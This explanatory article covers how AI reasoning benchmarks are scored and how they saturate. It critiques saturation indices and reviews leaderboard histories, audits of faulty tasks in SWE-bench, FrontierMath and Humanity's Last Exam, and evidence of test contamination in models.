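# Forecasting AI reasoning benchmarks, and whether they saturate before capabilities generalise

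## What a benchmark score measures, and what it means to saturate

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The tasks in a reasoning benchmark require several steps of inference. They include competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, programming problems and abstract puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI series. *RIP classic benchmarks*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects such tests, describes the classic benchmark as a set of short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts do better than the models. Most reasoning benchmarks are static, meaning their tasks do not change after release. In a dynamic benchmark, the maintainers replace, generate or extend the tasks over time. In an interactive benchmark, the system acts, sees the result and acts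 again, instead of giving a single answer.

Nobody can measure reasoning ability directly, as one measures height, and a benchmark offers only indirect evidence about it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quantity a construct, a term from social science. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric counts answers that match the key exactly. They use "construct validity" to mean how well the score supports claims about the phenomenon.

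### From a question to a score

A hypothetical benchmark has 500 multiple-choice questions. One of them is about an empty tank that holds 240 litres. One pump adds 40 litres an hour, a second adds 60, and a leak loses 20. How long does the tank take to fill? The options are (A) 2.4 hours, (B) 3 hours, (C) 5 hours and (D) 12 hours. The net inflow is 80 litres an hour, so the answer key lists B. Option A is included to catch anyone who forgets the leak.

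The testing software puts the question into a template, which might tell the model to think step by step and end with a line that gives the letter of its answer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software libraries that run the same science test, each with its own template and default settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The software then sends the prompt to the model, which returns some lines of working and a final line with the letter B. A short program extracts the letter from that line, finds that it matches the answer key and records a 1. If the model had written "three hours" without a letter, or reached a length limit before the last line, the program would have recorded a 0, even if the working was good.

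Models do not give the same reply every time, so careful evaluators run each question more than once. Suppose the model gets the tank question right in three runs out of four, for an average score of 0.75. Its expected score would be 0.98 if the scoring rule requires at least one of three attempts to succeed, and 0.42 if it requires all three to succeed. Readers therefore need to know which rule produced a percentage to interpret it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains both rules and recommends each for a different use.

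The benchmark score is the average mark over all 500 questions. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the lowest score to expect in practice is not always zero. A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores.

The software around the model during a test, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. For the tank question it does little more than format text. For a task such as repairing a large program, it supplies the tools, runs the model's commands, and keeps or discards the record of earlier steps, so the score depends on both the model and the harness. Evaluators who want a fair comparison give every model the same harness, while those who want to find the most a model can do adapt the harness to it. These aims conflict, and one leaderboard can contain both kinds of result.

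Test makers usually publish some tasks, so that developers can learn the format, and keep others in a private test set. Testing a commercial model normally means sending the tasks to its owner's servers. Unpublished tasks that have been sent to outside models in this way are called "semi-private".

### From the test questions to other questions

Strictly, a score of 80% on 500 questions measures accuracy on only those 500 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because a different sample of questions would have given a different score.

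A benchmark score is the average mark over the questions in a test, with each answer marked 1 or 0. The quantity of interest is the expected mark on a new question from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify using the score to estimate it: the test questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, but the error bounds are then wider.

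Contamination, the presence of test tasks, answers or close copies in a model's training data, breaks the first condition. A model trained on the tank question and its key can return B without doing any arithmetic, and training on a copy with different pumps would help it somewhat less. Independence can also fail without contamination. A developer who builds twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score has fitted the choice to the test, even though no version saw a test question in training.

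Near generalisation is success on new tasks of the same kind. For the invented benchmark, these would be new questions that the same writers produce to the same specification, including other problems about pumps and leaks. Far generalisation is success on new kinds of task, such as finding a leak from a waterworks' sensor logs. The difference is one of degree. Changing the numbers, rewording the question or adding an irrelevant sentence each moves a task a little further from the original, so an evaluator has to state beforehand which altered tasks still count as the same kind.

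Much of the argument about high benchmark scores comes from confusing near generalisation, the ability to answer new questions similar to those in the test, with broader ability. Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, says in the organisation's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that he is fairly sure models with high scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, can answer similar new questions. The score alone does not support the far larger claim that these models can do the work of a scientist with a doctorate.

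### Ceiling, saturation and stagnation

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a fully competent solver could get. If the answer key to the invented test is wrong for 10 of the 500 questions, a perfect solver scores 490, or 98%. A model that scores 99% has matched some of the wrong answers, through luck, contamination, or making the same mistake as the question writer. Finding the true ceiling means checking every question, which few people do. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the best score so far as a substitute.

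A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach the human level, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, because models can pass that level and still differ from one another. If the top models' scores are indistinguishable but far below the ceiling, the benchmark is in stagnation. Here are two invented leaderboards, each for a test of 500 questions with free-form answers.

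| Place | Leaderboard A | Leaderboard B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 correct (97.4%) | 17 correct (3.4%) |
| 2 | 486 (97.2%) | 16 (3.2%) |
| 3 | 485 (97.0%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| 4 | 484 (96.8%) | 14 (2.8%) |
| 5 | 483 (96.6%) | 13 (2.6%) |

The standard error of a score s on n questions is usually approximated as √(s(1 − s)/n). The standard error of the difference between first and fifth place is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, about 1.1 percentage points. To be significant at the 95% level, a gap must exceed 1.96 times that, or 2.1 points. The gap here is 0.8, so all five models are statistically tied. (Akhtar and colleagues use a smaller n in their saturation index, which makes ties easier to declare.) Because s(1 − s) takes the same values near 3% as near 97%, the arithmetic is identical for both leaderboards, and a test of statistical separation cannot distinguish them.

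The two tests differ in how much scores can still rise. If the ceiling of the first test is 490, the leader can gain only three more questions, so a vastly better model would score about the same as the present five. On the second test, 483 questions remain, so a better model could score 40% next month and the ranking would be meaningful again.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a small model of this. A question best separates the leading systems when its difficulty is close to their ability, because they all solve much easier questions and all fail much harder ones. Contamination makes a question less useful whatever its difficulty. As ability rises, the second test's questions come into the useful range, while the first test's questions drop further out of it.

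We need to know the highest achievable score on a benchmark before we can tell whether it is saturated, because broken tasks can lower that ceiling. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. Suppose that 480 of the 500 questions behind Leaderboard B refer to a diagram that the harness never shows. The ceiling is then 20 questions, or 4%, so the test is close to saturation even though its scores are only 3%.

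### Three explanations of a full score

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 97% within a year. The central question is how much of the rise each of three explanations accounts for.

(a) The score reaches the ceiling, but the same models fail comparable tasks they haven't seen. The models have learned the test, or something close to it, and the ability it is meant to measure has improved much less than the score.

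(b) The models already have broad ability. They can do what the test was meant to measure and more, but their scores are too close to the maximum to show further improvement.

(c) The score changes because of faulty tasks or test settings, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. This happens when someone corrects the answer key, relaxes the grader, allows more attempts or changes the harness.

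The choice among these explanations matters because people act on scores. Developers use them to decide which version of a model to release, and customers use them to decide whether to switch to it. Safety policies base safeguards on the capabilities that tests reveal. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) notes that the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evidence that evaluations are valid beyond the test conditions. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores, but scores near the maximum cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. People who mistake success on a learned test for a broad ability will trust a system with work that it cannot do, and people who make the opposite mistake will put safeguards in place too late.

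Each explanation leads one to expect different results elsewhere.

| Explanation | New tasks of the same kind | New kinds of task | Real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Full score, but failure on comparable unseen tasks | Scores fall well below the old ones | Little improvement | Little improvement |
| (b) Broad ability, with progress hidden by the ceiling | Scores stay near the ceiling | Success; on harder tasks the tied models separate again | Newer models do better although the old test ties them |
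| (c) Faulty tasks or changed settings | No matching rise once the tasks are sound and the settings constant | No matching rise | No matching rise |

New tasks of the same kind are the most direct check on explanation (a), but if they are harder than the originals, scores will fall even for models that memorised nothing. Having people attempt both sets can show whether they are equally hard. The new tasks must also have been written after the model's training data was collected, and the prompt, harness and grader must stay the same, or the effect of a changed setting will be mistaken for a failure to generalise.

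Evaluators can check explanation (c) separately by keeping the model fixed and varying the test. They can regrade stored replies with a corrected key, and they can run the same model in two harnesses. Any change in the score is then due to the test. Anthropic describes one fault that regrading catches, in which a grader expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong.

New kinds of task help test explanation (b), though the results could well be mixed. A model might solve every fresh tank problem but fail to interpret the sensor logs. Its score would then accurately measure a real but narrow skill, and only the broader claim based on that score would be wrong. Comparing scores across many models also helps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and the much harder FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlate no more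 strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on geography trivia, there is little reason to say that the two benchmarks measure mathematical ability in particular.

Results in real work come closest to what most people want to know, but they are the hardest to connect to a benchmark score. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a case from legal research in which a benchmark result and a study of a system in use can both be sound without either supporting the other. The system, its users, the conditions and the outcome that counts as success may all differ between the test and the workplace, and each difference needs its own evidence. If a law firm gains nothing from a model that scored 97%, the model may have learned the test rather than the broader skill, or the firm may have given a capable model a poor harness and the wrong files.

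## How quickly benchmarks saturate: the leaderboard record

In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model at release solved about 6% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. The table compares this record with those of three other reasoning benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score at release | Later best score | Change in tasks or conditions |
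|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.9% (GPT-2, March 2021) | 99.2% (o3, 2025) | The release score is for the full MATH set, from which the 500 problems come |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 87.7% (Grok 4, 2025) | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.25% (o4-mini, July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 99.9% with a different harness |

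The figures for MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond come from Akhtar and colleagues, whose leaderboard data stop with models of 2025, so newer models may have passed both leaders. The Tier 4 score at release, equal to three problems out of 48, comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the page of a prediction market that opened the same day. The later scores have better sources. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The 98% is OpenAI's own figure, from *GPT-6 Astra*. By 12 September 2026, AI systems had solved every problem in the set at least once and Epoch AI had declared the set saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

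Epoch AI revised the test on 12 June 2026, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so the 38% and the 98% are scores on different versions. The revision can explain only part of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 original problems. If all 12 corrections had turned a wrong mark into a right one, and it had failed all 7 of the deleted problems, its score would have been 30 out of 41, or 73%. The remaining 25 points must come from something else, such as a better model, a better harness, more computing time or prior knowledge of the problems.

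Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive puzzle test, when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. Half a year later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The model saturated the test, scoring 99.9%, in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests.

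Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions released in January 2025, has saturated more slowly. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, from about a year later, the fifth-ranked model was 11.4 points behind the leader. The error they publish for that gap fits two pairs of scores, about 38% and 26% or about 74% and 62%, so the leader was well short of full marks in either case.

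Humanity's Last Exam seems to have still been useful in June 2026, based on the weighting in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026). Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, weights benchmarks by how far apart they place the ten best recent models, how many models report a score and how new those models are. He lists the exam and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, among the harder tests that gain weight in recent data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, also still separated the leading models in 2026, although OpenAI has found faulty tasks in it.

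### Score curves up to 2021

Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 are well known partly because they saturated so quickly. Finding out how common that is requires records from many benchmarks, including obscure ones. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository, covering 2008 to mid-2021. Only 1,935 had results from three or more dates, so nearly half had almost no history to study.

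The team then drew a curve of successive record scores wherever at least five records spanned at least a year. This gave 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since researchers score some benchmarks in several ways. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape. The record rose steadily in 460 curves, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped in 241. Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation or stagnation, especially in the most recent years of their data. They also found the jumps hard to predict.

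These curves cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. To compare benchmarks that use different metrics, the team measured each improvement r as a share of the distance between the first score and the best one:

r = (new record − previous record) / (best score − first score)

This formula does not include the ceiling, so a record that rises from 10% to 20% and stops can have the same shape as one that rises from 60% to 99%. Ott and colleagues point out that a curve can flatten because scores have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest.

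Their rules would also exclude the fastest cases. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months, which is shorter than the one-year minimum, and a test that models solve in two or three jumps has too few record results. After checking a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that the repository held only about a third of all record results. Their survey is good evidence that scores often levelled off early before mid-2021, but weak evidence about how many tests had no room left for improvement.

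### An index from a single leaderboard

Akhtar and colleagues (ICML 2026) used one snapshot of each leaderboard instead of its history. Their saturation index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the error in measuring that gap.

Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores, written as fractions, and n the number of questions. The calculation starts from the usual standard error of a score, √(s(1 − s)/n), but replaces n with an "effective" size of n^0.5, or √n. The error of the gap is then

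E = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

The gap measured in units of its error is R = (s₁ − s₅)/E, and the index is S = exp(−R²). S is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

The square root is a practical compromise and does not come from sampling theory. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest would have errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated. The square root weakens this effect, but it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100.

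Here is the calculation for an invented test with 10,000 questions.

| First model | Fifth model | Size used | Error of the gap | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 90% | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 92% | 85% | 100 | 4.5 points | 1.56 | 0.09 |
| 92% | 90% | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 4.94 | Almost 0 |

With scores of 92% and 90%, the error is twice the gap, and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. If the fifth model scores 85% instead, S drops to 0.09. But with the full n, even 92% and 90% are almost five standard errors apart, which an ordinary significance test would treat as a clear difference.

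### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks named in 61 evaluation documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards, then added others of scarce types, such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers annotated the final 60 benchmarks, and the team compared saturation across 14 properties, including age, size, language and answer format.

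Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. It was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The study also compared benchmarks by how they were made.

| Property | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to test data | 56 public, 4 private | No detectable difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No detectable difference |
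| Question templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Language | 44 English only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual tests less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Documented faults | 40 with, 20 without | Tests with faults more saturated, but 21 months older on average |
| Writers of the questions | Experts, crowdworkers and others | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages |

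Citations predicted saturation, but not after the team accounted for age. In a regression that included all the main properties, age and the number of questions were most consistently associated with the index.

### How well the findings hold up

The age trend is not statistically significant, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, although elsewhere in the paper they write that age strongly predicts saturation. The difference between 42.9% and 54.5% is 11.6 points, and its standard error is at least 12.8 points however the 60 benchmarks are split into two groups, so chance could easily have produced it. The selection of benchmarks may also hide part of a real trend, because most of the 60 had to appear in at least five recent reports, which leaves out older tests that developers abandoned once they were saturated.

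The study found no benefit from private test sets, but that finding rests on only four benchmarks. If privacy made no difference, four benchmarks drawn at random from these 60 would all fall outside the highly saturated group about 6% of the time. So even if all four private tests had fallen outside that group, a simple count would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The study therefore had little chance of detecting a benefit, yet Akhtar and colleagues' conference slides list private test sets among the myths about what prevents saturation. The comparison of answer formats is stronger because the groups are larger, though it too could miss a difference of 20 percentage points.

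The apparent effect of test size comes partly from how the index is defined. For a given pair of scores, R grows with the fourth root of n, so a test with 16 times as many questions has twice the R and a lower S. A regression of S on the number of questions will tend to show this relationship whatever the leaderboards look like. Larger tests do distinguish close competitors better, but that follows from sampling theory, and the 60 benchmarks add little independent evidence for it.

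The choice of √n also affects how many benchmarks count as saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated the calculation with the full n, they got a similar ranking of benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the index has five bands, from very low to very high, and only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index with the full n equals the published index raised to the power √n. The next table applies this conversion to the paper's five worked cases.

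| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Almost 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Almost 0 |

Using the full n does not fix everything. The index for MATH-500 falls to 0.14, in the low band, even though the top five models all score between 98.2% and 99.2% and almost anyone would call the test saturated. The bands are part of the problem. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as tied when the gap between them is no more than 1.96 times its error, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02 or more. By that rule, their published S of 0.22 for Humanity's Last Exam is also a tie, although they describe the exam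 as still separating models strongly. With the full n, the same gap is 8.7 times its error.

The index's ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29, but even the ranking depends on which models are compared. The published index rates LiveCodeBench, a programming test that its makers keep refreshing, as highly saturated. Hudson, who measures the spread of the top ten models instead of the gap between first and fifth, finds that versions of LiveCodeBench still separated the leading models in 2026.

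### Ties near zero

The index tests only whether the top scores are close together, not whether they are near the ceiling. Because the best observed score stands in for the ceiling, the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its leaders score only about 79%, which the paper describes as a sign of stagnation. On a test of 500 questions, first- and fifth-place scores of 97.4% and 96.6% give an index of 0.98, and so do scores of 3.4% and 2.6%.

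The problem is clearest when most models score nothing. If the fifth model scores 0 and the leader scores a fraction p, the formula reduces to

S = exp( −p√n / (1 − p) )

For a small p, this is close to 1 unless the test is very large. On a test of 100 tasks where every model scores under 1%, as on ARC-AGI-3 at its release, S is above 0.90. That counts as very high saturation, on a test that models had barely begun to solve. (ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, so the formula is only approximate there.)

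A newer test produced almost the same situation. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The index here is 0.78, the same as for the invented test with scores of 92% and 90%.

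Mistaking stagnation for saturation can lead someone to retire a test too early. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues use ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that can end with a breakthrough in how models work. ARC-AGI-3 became informative within six months. Anyone who used the index in March 2026 to decide whether to keep ARC-AGI-3 would have discarded it just before it started to separate models. Reporting the leader's score next to the index would have prevented the mistake.

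### Are benchmark lifetimes getting shorter?

The speed at which scores rose on Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that benchmarks no longer last as long as they used to. The model by Esposito and Zhang gives a theoretical reason to expect this if test makers have a fixed budget. In the model, a test lasts longer if its questions start further ahead of the best systems, but each further step in difficulty is assumed to cost more than the last. With a fixed budget, the head start therefore shrinks as models improve, and tests have shorter lifetimes even if progress is steady. This need not happen if budgets grow or hard questions become cheaper to write.

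In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the speed of saturation as an open empirical question. They argue that researchers would need to define in advance when a benchmark stops being useful, and to have dated score histories with error estimates. The studies above each lack part of this. Ott and colleagues have dated histories, but no error estimates and no data after mid-2021. Akhtar and colleagues estimate error, but from a single snapshot, which shows whether a benchmark is saturated but not how long that took.

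Hudson comes closer to measuring how long benchmarks can separate the leading models. For a group of programming benchmarks, he calculates the spread of the top ten models' scores each month from 2022 to 2026, counting only models from the previous twelve months. HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, stopped separating the top models early on. Two newer tests, SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot, still separated them in 2026. This small group gives no evidence that newer tests saturate sooner. However, the scores come from an aggregator of published results, and Hudson gives no error estimates, so some of the spread may reflect differences in how developers ran the tests.

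Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether benchmarks are saturating faster. Models reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE, a language test from 2019, within eighteen months, according to a paper that Esposito and Zhang cite. Scores on Tier 4 took fourteen months to rise from 6% to 98%, which is not much faster. MATH took about four years, and models still had plenty of room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam after one. These periods are not quite comparable, because the SuperGLUE figure ends when models passed the human score, which may have been before the test was saturated.

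A list of saturated benchmarks also makes recent lifetimes look shorter than they are. Suppose researchers release two benchmarks every year, one that lasts one year and one that lasts four. At the end of 2026, both benchmarks from 2020 are saturated, and their average lifetime is two and a half years. The longer-lived benchmark from 2024 will not saturate until 2028, so the list includes only the short-lived one, and the average for that year seems to be one year. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they count each of those patients as having survived at least that long. A fair estimate of benchmark lifetimes would have to count unsaturated benchmarks in the same way.

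## Checking the tests: faulty tasks, leaked answers and altered questions

Leaderboards show how fast scores rose but not why, so researchers have examined the tests. Some audit individual tasks for wrong answer keys, missing information and graders that reject good work. Others change the questions and measure whether the same models can still answer them.

### Audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, then writes a change that must pass hidden tests from the original repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they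 reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests were too narrow and required details that the description never mentions. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One repair to a mathematics library fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. A further 5.1% had other problems.

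The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, and faulty tasks are likely to be common among those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

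Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. If the hidden tests barely check the requested feature, an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

### How faulty tasks lower the ceiling

If 6 of the 100 answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 94. A model that scores 97 must have given at least 3 of the key's wrong answers, and it may have given all 6 and missed 3 of the sound questions.

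If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, a model could pass at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. The record in February 2026 was just below that, at 80.9%. A model that scored 90% would have passed 450 tasks, including at least 32 of the faulty ones.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is already above the estimated ceiling of 75% to 77%. Depending on whose count one uses, 23% to 25% of the tasks have faults that should block a correct solution, excluding tasks whose tests are too easy to pass. The best model must therefore have passed between 26 and 37 tasks that it should have failed.

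This doesn't prove that the model had memorised the answers. A model that works out an arithmetic question for itself will rarely match a wrong answer, but a faulty coding task may just be very hard. OpenAI describes the 82 tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". A capable model might guess the name `get_annotation` from nearby functions, or notice all three faults in the mathematics library and fix them. A model might also copy the fix from a project's record of past changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models did this, according to *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* in The Decoder, a technology news site.

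A model that scores below the ceiling may still have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One is a Django task that requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the full test, slightly more than the record score had risen in the previous six months. Some of the differences that Hudson found between the leading models on SWE-bench Verified may therefore reflect what the models remember.

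### Corrections to FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, it changed or removed 19 of 50. If each of those errors made the correct answer count as wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the original version of that tier. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements.

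Humanity's Last Exam has similar problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the exam's 2,500 questions into 668 that were sound as published, 1,143 that they could repair and 689 whose validity they could not determine. Two teams of experts proposed repairs independently, and a third group chose or combined them. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scoring. The researchers then ran eight models five times each on the text-only questions and tabulated the results for seven, four of which are shown here.

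| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The edited questions are those where the question or the final answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on them and 10 on the whole set, which implies that they make up about 26% of the text-only questions. The other models' gains in the table imply the same share. If the old key marked every correct answer to an edited question as wrong, the highest possible score on the original set was about 74%. It was probably somewhat higher, since the models got some of those questions right under the old key.

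These gains may be overstated. The reviewers used answers from AI models as evidence, so some corrections may favour the answers models usually give. After correction, all seven models in the team's table did better on the edited questions than on the test as a whole. That could reflect such a bias, but it could also be because wrong answer keys had made easy questions look hard. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. Still, FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, also found many errors. Its reviewers judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

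On both tests the errors made models look worse than they were, and on Humanity's Last Exam none of those seven models overtook another after the correction. Faulty tasks can therefore explain why scores stall, or why they jump when someone fixes the answer key, but not how a model gets nearly full marks on a test with a bad key.

### Signs that a model has seen the test

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model reciting test material that was not in its prompt. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and the reference solution, then had it question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns to find out what they had memorised. All three reproduced exact details of some tasks or fixes. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given these details away. The audit shows that all three models had been trained on some of the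 test, but OpenAI published only examples and no count of affected tasks, so it is unclear how much this raised their scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives counts of leaked test questions for four base models, which are language models before the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole text, any options and the reference answer all matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, leaked 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, and reproduced a typing error, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

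The study then recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The adjusted score is a lower bound, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised.

| Test | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the others |
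|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions that it did not recite. Only a test on new questions can show whether it can do school mathematics or whether it also trained on the unrecited ones but cannot repeat them word for word.

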